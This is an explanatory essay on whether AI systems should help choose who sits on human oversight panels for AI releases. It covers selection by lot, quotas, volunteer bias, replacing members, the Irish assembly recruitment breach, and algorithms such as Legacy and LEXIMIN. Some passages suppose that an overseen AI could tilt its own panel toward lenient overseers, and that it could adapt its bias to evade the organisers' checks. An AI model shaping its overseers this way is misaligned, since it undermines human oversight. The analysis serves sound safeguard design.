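# Should AI systems choose who sits on human oversight panels?

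## Oversight panels, selection by lot, and three roles an AI could take

An oversight panel is a group of people with a formal say over what an artificial intelligence (AI) system or its developer may do. It might approve or delay the release of a new model, set conditions on its use, or require the developer to fix a fault before release. The panel's decisions depend partly on the evidence its members see and partly on who they are.

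Software already helps draw the members of citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public, chosen by lot, hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. More capable AI systems could take over other parts of the work, such as deciding whom to invite or interview, and a developer could even give that work to the system the panel is meant to judge. The risk would depend on how much freedom each step leaves to the selector, the person or system that decides whom to invite, rank, draw or replace.

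### What an oversight panel does

Oversight is a narrower job than lawmaking. In *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, the political theorist Bagg argues that citizens drawn at random would make poor legislators because of the nature of the job, not a lack of ability. Legislation has no fixed subject and every decision affects others, so newcomers would need years of training, and the experts and facilitators who trained them could steer them. Bagg would instead have citizens serve on "citizen oversight juries", which would judge between rival claimants in a particular case by well-defined standards, much as a trial jury does. Members would need little preparation, which leaves less room for manipulation.

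A decision about releasing an AI model only partly fits this description. If a rule already says what a developer must show, and the panel decides whether the developer has shown it, the panel works much like a jury. But if members must decide for themselves how dangerous a model is and how much danger is acceptable, they will rely heavily on whoever briefs them, and even a fairly drawn panel could make a bad decision.

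### Appointment, open application and lot

Under appointment, someone in authority names the members. The AI developer OpenAI fills its Safety and Security Committee this way. The company's board formed the committee in 2024, with chief executive Sam Altman among the directors leading it (OpenAI, 2024). Later that year Altman stepped down and the committee became a board oversight body under Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. According to OpenAI, the committee has the authority to delay a release until the company has addressed safety concerns. Fortune (2025) reported that the other three members also sat on OpenAI's board, and that Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release.

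Appointed overseers are sometimes critical of those they oversee. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who joined the committee in September 2026, wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Still, the people who appoint overseers can pick critics or friends as they like. Bagg objects that under both appointment and election, wealthy and powerful actors can often ensure that posts go to officials sympathetic to their interests.

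With open application, people put themselves forward and an organiser picks among them, often for their knowledge or experience. *Mini-Public Selection* (Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia, 2023) uses a panel on AI regulation as a cautionary example. If the organisers filter applicants for expertise in technology, which seems sensible, they may unintentionally favour the young and the educated. Older people and those with less access to technology may then have too few seats, although they too have a stake in the outcome.

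The remaining method is sortition, or choosing the members of a public body by lot. In spring 2026, an assembly chosen this way in Snohomish County, Washington, spent three weekends on how the county government should use AI. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that the assembly had 29 residents and made 35 recommendations, which the county council has said it will consider. This advisory role gives the assembly less power than OpenAI's committee has over releases. Proposals now go further. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), for example, calls for a citizens' assembly on how fast the most advanced AI should develop.

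Theorists have valued selection by lot because it keeps reasons out of the final choice. Dowlen (2009), in *Sorting Out Sortition*, calls this property "arationality" and regards it as a protection against people who would manipulate a selection for private or partisan ends. Stone (2010), in *Three Arguments for Lotteries*, describes a "sanitizing effect" but stresses that a lottery also excludes good reasons.

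A lottery is the proper method when the bad reasons it blocks outweigh the good ones it excludes, according to *The Luck of the Draw*, a review of Stone's book on the subject in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. For an oversight panel, a lottery would prevent anyone with an interest in the verdict from choosing the judges, but it would also rule out selecting them for competence. Delannoi, Dowlen and Stone conclude in *The Lottery as a Democratic Institution* that sortition contributes most when the people it selects act as impartial guardians of the political system and leave policy to others. Bagg, who draws on Dowlen's history of the practice, reaches a similar view.

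### The two stages of modern sortition

In an ideal lottery, every member of the public would have the same chance of a seat, and everyone drawn would serve. Courts can compel jurors to attend, but organisers of a citizens' assembly can only invite people, so they select members in two stages. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) describes the process. Organisers first send invitations to thousands of randomly chosen people, and those who agree to serve form the pool. A selection algorithm then uses a set of quotas to draw one panel from the pool.

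Assemblies typically have 30 to 150 members (Wichowsky, *Citizens' Assemblies*, 2026), and invitations far outnumber seats. Organisers of an assembly in Deschutes County, Oregon, mailed 12,750 letters and seated 30 people (MIT Center for Constructive Communication, *CCC and DemNext take the first step towards developing a more transparent*, 2024).

A plain lottery among the volunteers would be the simplest way to finish, but it would not give a representative panel. Every volunteer has an equal chance of being chosen, so groups that volunteer more readily, who tend to include college graduates, would be over-represented. In an example from the 2023 brief by Flanigan and colleagues, 18 percent of the public is "not very concerned" about climate change but only 5 percent of the pool is, so a plain lottery for 100 seats would seat about five such people instead of 18.

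Quotas correct this. A quota is a minimum and maximum number of seats for people with a given feature, so in the climate case the organisers might require between 16 and 20 members who are not very concerned. They usually set quotas on several features at once, such as age, gender, education and place of residence, and sometimes on attitudes. An alternative is stratified sampling, which divides people into groups and draws a set number at random from each. It works well for one or two features but becomes unwieldy with more, because two genders, five age bands, three levels of education and eight districts make 240 groups, far more than most panels have seats. With quotas, organisers don't have to fill each of those groups, because every member counts towards a separate quota for each feature.

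Quotas make a panel representative only on the features the organisers choose. Delannoi and colleagues warn that a lottery confined to volunteers can radically over-represent a small group with unusual preferences. People with strong views about AI, for or against, could be such a group, and a quota on age or district would not reveal them. Delannoi and colleagues also report the political theorist John Burnheim's opposing view that drawing from volunteers is a strength because it gives decisions to the people who care most about them. They reply that volunteers may want different things from the public, and that people who care about a subject do not always learn about it.

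Selection by lot also protects only the draw itself. Between 2017 and 2018, an employee recruiting for the Irish Citizens' Assembly bypassed the random step and brought in seven participants through his personal connections. Flanigan and colleagues recount that activists who opposed the assembly's recommendations then questioned whether it was biased.

### An invented example: 40 seats, 400 volunteers

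The following example, with invented numbers, covers all of these steps. A developer wants to release a new AI model, which requires at least 21 votes from a panel of 40 members of the public. The organisers invite 20,000 people at random, and 400 of them, or 2 percent, volunteer. A selection algorithm draws the 40 members from these volunteers. The organisers also choose some alternates in advance to replace any members who drop out. The proportions are plausible, since one of the ten real pools that Flanigan and colleagues studied in 2021 had 404 volunteers for 40 seats.

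When the pool doesn't match the public, quotas make a panel representative by giving pool members unequal chances of selection. Suppose that 40 panel members are drawn from a pool of 400, and that 60 percent of the pool has a university degree, compared with 35 percent of the public. A plain lottery would seat 24 graduates on average, while a proportionate panel has 14. If quotas hold the number at 14, the 240 graduates in the pool compete for 14 seats and the 160 others compete for 26. A graduate's selection probability (the chance of ending up on the panel) is then about 6 percent on average, against about 16 percent for a non-graduate. The average over the whole pool is 10 percent with or without quotas.

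There are about 2 × 10⁵⁵ ways to pick 40 people out of 400. Quotas rule out many of these panels but typically leave far too many to list. The remaining panels are all equally acceptable under the rules, but their members may think very differently about AI, so a selector who can choose among them could influence the verdict.

A lenient overseer is a panel member more likely than the average person to approve what the overseen system does or proposes. Tilt is the difference between the views of the chosen panel and those of the pool or public it represents. If half of the 400 volunteers are inclined to approve the release, and 24 of the 40 panel members are, the panel has a tilt of ten percentage points towards approval, which could decide the vote when the threshold is 21.

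A panel can tilt through luck alone, so a tilt is not in itself a sign of interference. In a plain lottery from this pool, the number of members inclined to approve would typically be about three above or below 20. Delannoi and colleagues accordingly advise several hundred members where the aim is a faithful cross-section of the public. Unlike luck, shaping pushes in a consistent direction, so it would show up more clearly over many draws, or in the odds themselves, than in any one panel.

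### Three roles for AI

People may mean very different things by "AI choosing the panel", and evidence about one does not carry over to another. A proof about the odds in a lottery program does not apply to a model that ranks applicants. Similarly, an experiment in which a model favoured some job applicants would not show that it favours people who would be lenient towards it.

The most modest role is that of fixed lottery software. Its developers write down the whole procedure, outsiders can inspect it, and it does not change with experience. Many people would not call it AI. De Azevedo and Gölz (2026) note in *Maximally Random Sortition* that organisers already widely use such algorithms through an open-source tool and the website panelot.org.

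In this role, an AI would shape the overseers through design choices that change people's odds of selection, and it could do so without intending to. Flanigan and colleagues point out that any selection algorithm gives each possible panel some probability of being chosen, whether or not anyone planned those probabilities. In the real pool of 404 volunteers, the older algorithm they tested in 2021 gave at least one person a chance of 0.11 percent or less, although the average was 9.9 percent and a different algorithm could give everyone at least 4.7 percent. There is no sign that the older algorithm's designers wanted to keep anyone out. They had concentrated on the difficult task of finding a panel that met the quotas and had not controlled individual odds.

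A learned model, by contrast, gets its behaviour from training on data, and nobody has written out the rule by which it selects one person over another. It might choose which addresses receive letters, interview the 400 volunteers, or rank them by how well they seem likely to serve. Any of these uses brings back reasons for choosing particular people, which selection by lot had removed, and the organisers may be unable to say what those reasons are.

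Shaping here means that whatever the model has learned to favour correlates with certain views. Suppose the organisers of the 40-seat panel ask a model to find people who will accept the invitation and attend every session. If reliable attenders also trust technology companies more than other people do, the panel will tilt towards approval, even though nobody asked for leniency and it was never part of the training. The filter for technological expertise in the 2023 brief could slant a panel in the same way, although in that case an outsider could read the criterion and object to it.

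In the third role, the overseen system, or a closely related one such as another version from the same developer, does either of these jobs. This is the only role in which a system literally shapes its own overseers, because its output changes who will judge it. The danger depends on the job. If the system only runs published lottery software, the odds are the same as when a clerk runs it, and the open questions are whether it ran the software unaltered and entered all 400 names. If it interviews or ranks the volunteers, any tendency in how it judges people can affect the panel's verdict on it.

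In this role too, an AI system could bias the panel without intending to. It might treat enthusiasm about new technology as a sign of an engaged citizen, and so select lenient overseers. Deliberate bias would be harder to catch, because the system could adjust its choices to whatever checks the organisers ran. But even unintended bias could perpetuate itself. If a lenient panel approves the model, and the developer then uses that model or its successor to select the next panel, the same bias influences the choice of people who could have corrected it.

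## Invitations, volunteers and replacements

A lottery chooses only among people who volunteer, and some of those chosen may later drop out. Before the draw, organisers decide which list of people to use, how many letters to send and what the letters say. Afterwards, they replace members who leave. Gölz, Maly and colleagues (2025) note in *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* that most algorithmic work on assemblies concerns the step in between, choosing members from the volunteers. But a selector who shaped the pool or picked the replacements could also change the panel, without altering the lottery.

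### Registers and letters

To invite people at random, organisers need a list of them. In the Nordic countries they can draw names from a central population register, which makes it easy to give everyone an equal chance of being invited. Britain and the United States have no such register, so organisers write to random households on postal lists. According to survey research cited by Gölz and colleagues, these lists under-represent rural, Hispanic and non-English-speaking households, among others.

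Drawing addresses instead of people also changes each person's chance of being selected. For the Dublin Citizens' Assembly, organisers asked 14,000 random households to nominate one adult each, so an adult sharing a home with three others had, on average, a quarter of the chance of someone living alone. The Citizens' Assembly's *Selection of members* page for Dublin shows gaps in coverage in thinly populated areas where many homes lack a unique postal address.

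Germany has good registers, but each municipality keeps its own, and organisers must apply to each one separately. For a national assembly on nutrition, the Bundestag, the German parliament, planned 20,000 invitations for 160 seats and began by drawing 84 municipalities at random. According to Gölz and colleagues, the organisers wanted to send exactly 20,000 letters, write to no more than 80 municipalities at once, and give every resident the same chance of an invitation. These aims were hard to reconcile. Many municipalities are also reluctant to let organisers sample more than about 10 percent of their residents. Splitting the letters equally between 80 municipalities would mean 250 each, but a village of 300 people might accept only 30.

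Organisers had coped by relaxing the first two aims, but Gölz and colleagues show that an algorithm can meet all the aims. It calculates how many letters each municipality would receive for every possible value of a random number. One draw of that number then determines the whole mailing. The software is fixed, so an outsider could check the odds it gives each municipality.

Organisers sometimes deliberately give people unequal chances of being invited. Climate Assembly UK, which the House of Commons had commissioned to discuss how the country should reach net zero emissions, began sending out 30,000 letters in November 2019. Four-fifths went to addresses drawn at random from the whole country. The rest went to random addresses in the most deprived areas, where the organisers expected fewer replies. The Bundestag instead made its mailing large enough to bring in sufficient volunteers from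 groups that seldom respond, such as people without an academic background. Both published what they did and why, so critics could judge their methods.

### Who accepts

Usually only 2 to 5 percent of the people invited agree to take part, according to Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020) in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*. Climate Assembly UK did slightly better. It received 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats from 30,000 letters, a rate of about 5.8 percent.

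People who accept invitations differ from those who don't, most visibly in education. Scientific American's *Citizens' Assemblies Are Upgrading Democracy* reports that 63 percent of the British volunteers had the highest level of qualification, compared with 27 percent of the public. People worried about climate change were also over-represented, as one would expect, since the invitation was to spend several weekends discussing how to cut emissions.

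An unusual Austrian assembly shows how far money and publicity might change this. In 2024 the heiress Marlene Engelhorn set up the Good Council, a privately run assembly of 50 people, to decide how to give away €25 million of her inheritance. Members received €1,200 per weekend, compared with €100 for members of the government's climate assembly. Haselmayer (2025) reports in *Participation in the Good Council* that 1,424 of the 10,000 people invited from the central register signed up (14.2 percent), when about 5 percent would have been normal.

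The higher response did not remove the skew. University graduates' share of the volunteers was 2.3 times their share of the population, while the share with only compulsory schooling was less than two-fifths of that group's share of the population. People who considered the distribution of wealth in Austria fair were also underrepresented, making up about 13 percent of the volunteers, roughly half their share of the public. In a follow-up survey, money mattered most as a motive to the unemployed, people with little interest in politics and those who knew less about the subject, which suggests pay can bring in people who would otherwise stay away. But the Good Council also attracted worldwide press coverage and had a fortune to distribute, so it is impossible to tell from this case alone how much of the response was due to pay.

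The larger pool did provide plenty of choice. Even the least willing groups produced enough volunteers to fill their quotas: 126 people with only compulsory schooling volunteered for that group's 12 seats. Haselmayer calculates that the final council differed from the population by an average of only 1.5 percent across 35 categories. One quota covered people's views of the wealth distribution, because the organisers had asked about them at registration. Climate Assembly UK had also set a quota on concern about climate change.

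Neither assembly used quotas to balance members' trust in government or companies, although trust in technology companies could matter more than age or region for a panel judging an AI developer.

The wording of an invitation can also alter the mix of volunteers in ways their demographics don't show. In 2023 Austria's statistics office sent 14,999 people one of three letters about one-day assemblies on the lessons of the pandemic. The standard letter emphasised participants' ideas and solutions, the second emphasised their experiences and problems, and the third stressed that the organisers wanted to hear different personal perspectives. Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues (2024), in *Representative Personalities?*, found that the third letter raised acceptance by about 17 percent compared with the standard one.

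The letters also attracted different people. Bechtold and colleagues measured "locus of control", roughly the belief that people's own efforts determine what happens to them. Those who attended scored higher than respondents to a separate survey of the public, but the gap was smaller among attendees who had received the third letter. Changing a few sentences had therefore changed who attended the assemblies, on a trait that quotas do not normally cover.

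The experiment is less informative about education. The paper reports that the third letter worked mainly on people who had finished high school and, contrary to the researchers' expectation, slightly reduced acceptance among those who had not. But the regression behind that result appears to have no separate term for education, so much of the contrast may just reflect that better-educated people accept more often, whichever letter they get.

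### A learned correction for self-selection

One way to undo self-selection is to estimate how likely each volunteer was to accept the invitation, then favour the unlikely ones in the draw. Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues developed this method in 2020. It gives a person who accepts with probability *q* a chance of selection proportional to 1/*q*. If graduates accept 4 percent of the time and non-graduates 1 percent, a non-graduate in the pool gets four times a graduate's chance of a seat. Multiplying the chance of accepting by the chance of selection gives everyone who might have received a letter about the same chance of serving.

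Organisers know nothing about the people who ignored the letter, so Flanigan and colleagues compared the volunteers with respondents to a public survey and fitted a model that estimates *q* from the differences. The model is simple, with a formula written by people and numbers learned from the data. It can also help groups that ordinary quotas miss, such as young women, who may not get their share of seats even when there are quotas for women and for young people.

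But the estimate uses only the features that both the registration form and the survey record. Two volunteers of the same age, gender and education receive the same *q*, even if one is enthusiastic about AI and the other is wary of it. If wary people accept half as often, the model will not correct for the difference.

### When members leave

Dropout varies widely between assemblies. At Climate Assembly UK, 108 of the 110 people selected took part, after the organisers filled some early vacancies. The Good Council replaced two of its 50 members over six weekends. The Irish Citizens' Assembly, which sat from 2016 to 2018 on subjects including abortion and climate change, replaced 53 members. Its *Selection of members* page lists 152 people who at some point held one of its 99 seats, and 20 of those who left had never attended a meeting.

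Dropout is also uneven. Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025) compiled records from 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada for *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*. Young people, Indigenous people, members of racial minorities, people in less permanent housing and those with the least education were disproportionately likely to drop out. These are largely people who find it harder to cope when a babysitter cancels or a shift changes. As a result, a panel that met every quota when its members were drawn may no longer do so by its first meeting.

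Organisers prepare for withdrawals in several ways. Climate Assembly UK chose five more people than it needed, giving extra seats to small groups and to groups more likely to leave. When someone withdrew before the first weekend, it looked in the pool for the closest match on all its criteria. The Good Council used its selection algorithm to pick 15 alternates and paid them €240 for each of the first three weekends in case it needed them. Some organisers select an entire duplicate panel.

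Assos and colleagues' method uses past dropouts to choose the alternates, in three steps:

1. A model estimates each member's risk of leaving from records of earlier assemblies. It multiplies a baseline rate by a factor for each of the member's features, such as age group or education.
2. The program simulates 300 possible outcomes. In each one it decides at random, according to those risks, which members leave.
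3. An optimisation program searches the remaining volunteers for the set of alternates that would best restore the quotas on average. It measures failure by how far each group ends up above or below its quota, relative to the quota's size.

If members under 30 are the most likely to leave, for example, the method selects more alternates under 30. It also accounts for combinations of traits, since one alternate who is young, rural and without a degree can fill several kinds of gap.

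In tests on three US assemblies that treated the estimated dropout risks as correct, the method needed only half as many alternates as panel members to match the best possible result, which comes from waiting until the dropouts are known and then choosing from the whole pool. The results were less clear when Assos and colleagues predicted each assembly's actual dropouts from data on the other two. The full method did best in one assembly, where its predictions were well calibrated. In the other two, a version that assumed everyone was equally likely to leave did better, although only one person had left one of those assemblies. The evidence for choosing alternates by their combinations of features is therefore stronger than the evidence for predicting who will leave. The researchers had to discard most of their 25 datasets because organisers had recorded different features, so better records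 could improve the predictions.

*Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth, 2025) presents a later method, which selects a somewhat larger panel at the outset instead of a separate list of alternates. The algorithm assumes that the estimated dropout risks may be wrong by a chosen margin and looks for the panel that would do best if those errors were as damaging as possible. Organisers can also set a minimum and maximum chance of selection for every volunteer.

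The researchers compared the new method with a version of the earlier one on data from six Australian assemblies. In simulations with moderate errors in the dropout estimates, the new method produced a final panel closer to the intended size in five of the six. It missed the target by about four people on average, against nearly seven for the earlier method. The new method tended to meet the quotas better only when the dropout estimates were badly wrong. Making people's chances more equal, by narrowing the gap between the highest and lowest selection probabilities, also made the quota violations larger.

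In all six assemblies in the comparison, the earlier method gave some volunteers a selection probability of 1 and others 0, so it was no longer a lottery. For an oversight panel, this matters more than a few empty seats. Assos and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their choice of alternates and warn that it could make the process much easier to manipulate. Anyone who knew the rule and the pool could work out who would be in reserve. Their method may also favour people unlikely to drop out. Assos and colleagues suggest finding many sets of alternates that perform almost equally well and drawing one at random, though the panel would then withstand dropouts somewhat less well.

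### The Irish recruitment case

The recruiter who bypassed the random step for the Irish Citizens' Assembly was looking for replacement members. The assembly had hired a polling company, RED C, to find its members. RED C's interviewers were supposed to go door to door in districts the company assigned them, starting at a random address and calling at every *n*th house until they had filled quotas for gender, age and social class. In autumn 2016 they recruited 99 members and 99 substitutes this way, and went out again as further vacancies arose.

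After the meeting of November 2017, the assembly needed 13 new members by January, and the search ran over Christmas. RTÉ's *Citizens' Assembly agreed with recruiters' pay rise* reports that the assembly had agreed to pay the recruiters more because the exercise was late and complex. Three recruiters found six of the members by the agreed method. A fourth found the other seven by telephone, through friends and family. Three of the seven lived in Cork, two in Dublin, and one each in Wexford and Louth.

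All seven attended the weekend of 13 and 14 January 2018, when the assembly voted on how Ireland should hold referendums. The assembly's secretariat discovered the breach through a randomised check of how recruiters had found people. RED C then audited all its recruitment for the assembly and concluded that this was an isolated incident. According to a statement by the Citizens' Assembly, the secretariat told the seven that they could take no further part. The Irish Times reported in *Seven Citizens' Assembly members not randomly recruited* that RED C had apologised and suspended the recruiter.

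The assembly could not subtract the seven votes from its results, so its chair, the retired judge Mary Laffoy, decided that the majority view on four questions could no longer be determined. On one of them, 52 percent had favoured a particular voting system for referendums with more than two options. With 99 members at most, that is about two votes more than half. Laffoy promised a full account in the assembly's report to parliament. She was satisfied that the assembly's work on its other topics was sound, since the seven had attended no other meeting.

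The dispute continued after that. The Pro Life Campaign, which opposed the assembly's 2017 recommendation to liberalise abortion law, demanded a full audit, according to RTÉ's *Red C suspends Citizens' Assembly recruiter* (2018). TheJournal.ie's *Dáil descends into row over Citizens' Assembly recruitment criticism* describes a shouting match in the lower house of parliament and a call to postpone the coming referendum.

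Nothing in the official statements suggests that the recruiter wanted a particular result. The assembly says that all its replacement members fitted the demographic quotas, so a count by age, gender and class would not have revealed the breach. A check on how recruiters had reached each person exposed it. Later Irish assemblies replaced door-to-door recruitment with letters to random households, which leaves individual recruiters much less discretion.

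The same assembly also left some seats empty. When four members withdrew after February 2017, during its work on abortion, the chair did not replace them because newcomers would have missed too much of the evidence. Only 95 members were due at the April meeting. Leaving seats empty makes a panel slightly less representative, but it prevents anyone from choosing the replacements.

### What a learned model could do

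A learned model could predict which neighbourhoods rarely reply and send them more letters. Climate Assembly UK used a simple rule to send more letters to deprived areas. The model could also draft several invitations and test them on small samples before the main mailing, and estimate which groups are likely to lose members so that the organisers can hold suitable people in reserve.

The same abilities would let a model reach sympathisers, and it could do so by accident. Suppose the organisers of an AI oversight panel ask a model to maximise acceptances per thousand letters. The British and Austrian pools suggest that people interested in a subject accept more readily, so the model could raise its score by writing to AI enthusiasts or using phrases that appeal to them. None of the experiments described here involved an AI choosing addresses or writing letters, so they show only that the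 opportunity exists.

Even a small effect of the invitation's wording on who volunteers could change a panel's decision. In the previous section's invented example, 20,000 letters produce 400 volunteers for a panel of 40, and a release needs 21 votes. If half the public is inclined to approve the release, half is not, and both halves accept at a rate of 2 percent, the pool splits 200 to 200. If the wording raises acceptance to 2.2 percent among the first half and lowers it to 1.8 percent among the second, the pool splits 220 to 180. With a plain lottery, and members who vote as they were first inclined, the chance of approval rises from about 43 percent to about 69 percent. The overall acceptance rate is still 2 percent, so the organisers would see nothing unusual.

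Quotas would not correct this tilt. Suppose the extra sympathisers are spread evenly, so that 55 percent of both the graduates and the non-graduates in the pool are inclined to approve. A panel with 14 graduates and 26 non-graduates will contain, on average, 0.55 × 14 + 0.55 × 26 = 22 people inclined to approve. With 20 of each, the average is still 22. Quotas for age or region also change nothing if the tilt is the same in every group. A quota reduces the tilt only to the extent that the hidden view is correlated with a feature the quota covers. Giving all volunteers an equal chance of selection does not help either, because the panel will, on average, have the same tilt as the pool.

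It takes even less to change the outcome by choosing a replacement. If the 40 members are split 20 to 20 over the release and one opponent leaves, a single replacement who favors it gives supporters a 21st vote. That person can match the departing member on every recorded feature. Drawing by lot from all the matching volunteers would remove the selector's choice, but it could not correct a pool that already favored one side.

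Organisers can remedy this by asking volunteers what they think of AI and setting a quota on the answers, but only if they ask about the view that matters and people reply truthfully. The Irish assembly twice asked every potential member about past, present or intended advocacy on its topics. Even so, the Irish Examiner's *Citizens' Assembly member replaced after link to pro-choice group emerges* reported that one man lost his place soon after the first meeting, when his past membership of a campaign group came to light.

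Organisers can also compare the volunteers with the public directly. In *The Good Council*, Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues (2025) surveyed the council's members, the volunteers whom the lottery had not selected and a sample of the population, to separate the effects of taking part from the effects of volunteering. The same design could show whether an oversight panel's volunteers were unrepresentative before the panel voted, as long as whoever ran the survey was not involved in sending the invitations.

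## How selection algorithms draw a panel

Many panels can satisfy the same quotas, so a selection algorithm needs a rule for choosing among them. That rule determines each volunteer's chance of serving and affects how much a volunteer can gain by lying on the registration form.

### Stratified sampling

With a single quota, the draw is simple. Suppose 300 graduates and 100 non-graduates volunteer for the 40-seat panel, and the organisers want 20 of each. Stratified sampling amounts to putting each group's names in a separate hat and drawing 20 from each. Every graduate has a 20/300, or 6.7 percent, chance of being chosen, and every non-graduate has a 20/100, or 20 percent, chance.

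Real quotas rarely fit stratified sampling. Flanigan and colleagues found in 2021 that it could not reproduce the quotas of any of the ten assemblies they studied, where organisers had set quotas on four to eight features at once. Organisers also often accept a range, such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40, but stratified sampling requires an exact number for every group.

Setting quotas on a few combinations of features helps only partly. In *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation*, Ebadian and Micha (2024) give the example of a panel that could meet joint quotas on gender and race and a separate quota on income, yet still have no high-income Black women.

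### Why overlapping quotas make the search hard

When each person counts towards several quotas, a choice that helps with one can break another. Suppose the organisers of the 40-seat panel also want 20 city residents and 20 rural residents, and that the 400 volunteers divide as follows:

- 160 graduates who live in the city
- 140 graduates who live in rural areas
- 90 non-graduates who live in the city
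- 10 non-graduates who live in rural areas

Any panel that is half graduates and half city residents has exactly as many city graduates as rural non-graduates. Only ten rural non-graduates volunteered, so no such panel can include more than ten of the 160 city graduates. The organisers never set that limit and might not notice it.

With six or seven features, such hidden limits multiply. Flanigan and colleagues proved that deciding whether a valid panel exists is "NP-hard", which means that no known method is fast on every input, and most computer scientists believe none exists. In their proof, every volunteer has three traits from a long list, and the quotas require exactly one panel member with each trait. A valid panel is then a group whose traits cover the whole list without overlaps. Finding such a group is a puzzle already known to be hard, and a program that could always find valid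 panels quickly could also solve it quickly.

Finding a panel that meets the quotas is much easier for real pools than in the worst case. Modern tools describe the problem as an integer linear program, a set of constraints on whole numbers, and pass it to a standard solver. Each volunteer *i* gets a variable x(i), which is 1 if that person is on the panel and 0 otherwise. For a panel of *k* people, the x(i) must add up to *k*. For every group with a quota, the sum of x(i) over its members must lie between the quota's minimum and maximum.

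Sometimes no panel drawn from the pool can satisfy the quotas. Older programs kept restarting in that case until the user gave up. A solver can prove that no valid panel exists, and Flanigan and colleagues' tool then suggests the smallest quota change that would allow one.

### Legacy: filling one seat at a time

The Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that recruits citizens' assemblies, used to rely on an algorithm that researchers call Legacy. It adds one person at a time. Before each pick it calculates, for every group *f* with a quota:

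need(f) = (minimum seats for f − members of f already chosen) / (members of f left in the pool)

The program finds the group that most needs panel members to meet its quota and randomly draws one of that group's members from the pool. Once a group reaches its maximum, the program removes the rest of that group from the pool. If it runs out of people or breaks a quota, it starts again.

In *Sortition*, a Harvard lecture, Procaccia (2025) works through an example with 20 volunteers and eight seats. One feature splits the volunteers 10 to 10 and another splits them 11 to 9, and each of the four groups must get at least four seats. The program draws each person from the group with the greatest need, which is the number of seats the group must still get divided by the number of volunteers it has left. The needs start at 4/10, 4/10, 4/11 and 4/9, so the first person comes from the group of nine.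 If that person also belongs to the first group of ten, the needs become 3/9, 4/10, 4/11 and 3/8, and the next person comes from the other group of ten.

Legacy does not control each person's chance of selection. Flanigan and colleagues constructed an extreme example in which a 200-seat panel must include at least 99 each of women, men, liberals and conservatives. The pool has 1,000 conservative men, 999 liberal women and one conservative woman. Drawing 100 men and 100 women at random would meet the quotas and give everyone a 10 percent chance. Under Legacy, the group with the greatest need alternates between liberals and men, so the program passes over the conservative woman in each of the first 198 picks, leaving her with a chance of at most 0.2 percent.

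In real pools, too, the people with the lowest chances under Legacy tended to have many features that were over-represented among the volunteers. They would probably be at a disadvantage in any pool for that assembly, because the same groups tend to volunteer readily each time. Other organisations' algorithms also filled seats one by one. The German firm IFOK, for example, filled the whole minimum for the group most in need of members before moving on to the next.

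### LEXIMIN: raising the lowest chance

Flanigan and colleagues instead compute a lottery over whole panels and then draw one panel from it. Each valid panel *P* has a probability λ(P), and these probabilities add up to 1. Volunteer *i*'s selection probability p(i) is the total probability of the panels that include that person. Organisers can therefore decide how they want the chances of selection spread among volunteers and have a program look for a lottery that comes as close to that as the quotas allow.

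The rule they put into practice, LEXIMIN, makes the lowest selection probability as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. In a small example from their paper, five people volunteer for three seats. Alice and Ciara are young women, Dan is a young man, Bob is an older man and Ella is an older woman. The panel must have two young members and one older member, with at least one member of each sex. Legacy would select Ella with probability 1/3 and Bob with probability 2/3. LEXIMIN gives each of them 1/2. Every valid panel has exactly one older member, so their probabilities must add up to 1, and the lower one can't exceed 1/2. The three young volunteers share the other two seats, with probability 2/3 each.

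For a realistic pool, a program can't list all the valid panels. It doesn't need to, because a mathematical result known as Carathéodory's theorem implies that some best lottery uses at most one more panel than there are volunteers. For 400 volunteers, that is 401 panels. The program finds a suitable set through a technique called column generation:

1. The solver finds a valid panel to start the list.
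2. The program calculates the best lottery over the panels on the list. It maximises a number *x* under the conditions that the λ(P) add up to 1 and that p(i) ≥ x for every volunteer.
3. This calculation also gives each volunteer a weight, which shows how much the result would improve if that person appeared on more panels. People with the lowest chances get the weight.
4. The solver searches all valid panels, including those not on the list, for the one with the highest total weight.
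5. If that panel would improve the lottery, the program adds it to the list and returns to step 2. If not, no lottery over any set of valid panels could do better.

This determines the lowest chance. The program then fixes the chances of the people who can't rise above that level and repeats the procedure for everyone else. Finally, it draws one panel at random from the lottery. Because the list of panels is short, organisers can print it and hold the draw in public.

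Flanigan and colleagues compared LEXIMIN with Legacy on the pools of ten assemblies from six organisations in Europe and North America, with panels of 20 to 170 seats. They ran Legacy 10,000 times on each pool to estimate each person's chance of selection, while the chances under LEXIMIN are exact.

In nine of the ten pools, Legacy gave at least one volunteer a chance of selection close to zero. The lowest chance under LEXIMIN was between 26 and 65 percent of the average chance, with a median of 49 percent. In the median pool, 46 percent of volunteers had a lower chance under Legacy than anyone had under LEXIMIN.

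The Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, also fell in every pool. The drop was 0.05 to 0.16 in all but one pool, which had loose quotas and where the algorithms hardly differed. The largest drop, from 0.59 to 0.43, is roughly the gap between income inequality in Namibia and in the United States. LEXIMIN took between one second and 67 minutes on an ordinary laptop.

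Whenever LEXIMIN finishes running on a pool, no other algorithm can give the person least likely to be chosen a higher chance under the same quotas. But this guarantee covers only chances within the pool, and it does not ensure that combinations of features are well represented. In the largest of the ten pools, some groups defined by two features had a share of the panel that differed from their share of the population by more than 15 percentage points, under both LEXIMIN and Legacy. The guarantee also depends on the registration forms being accurate.

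### Minimax and Goldilocks: limiting the highest chance

LEXIMIN raises low chances of selection, however high the others become. In the pool with 160 city graduates and 10 rural non-graduates, the city graduates have the lowest chances, and each one on the panel must be matched by a rural non-graduate. LEXIMIN therefore puts all 10 rural non-graduates on every panel, which gives each city graduate a 10/160, or 6.3 percent, chance of serving.

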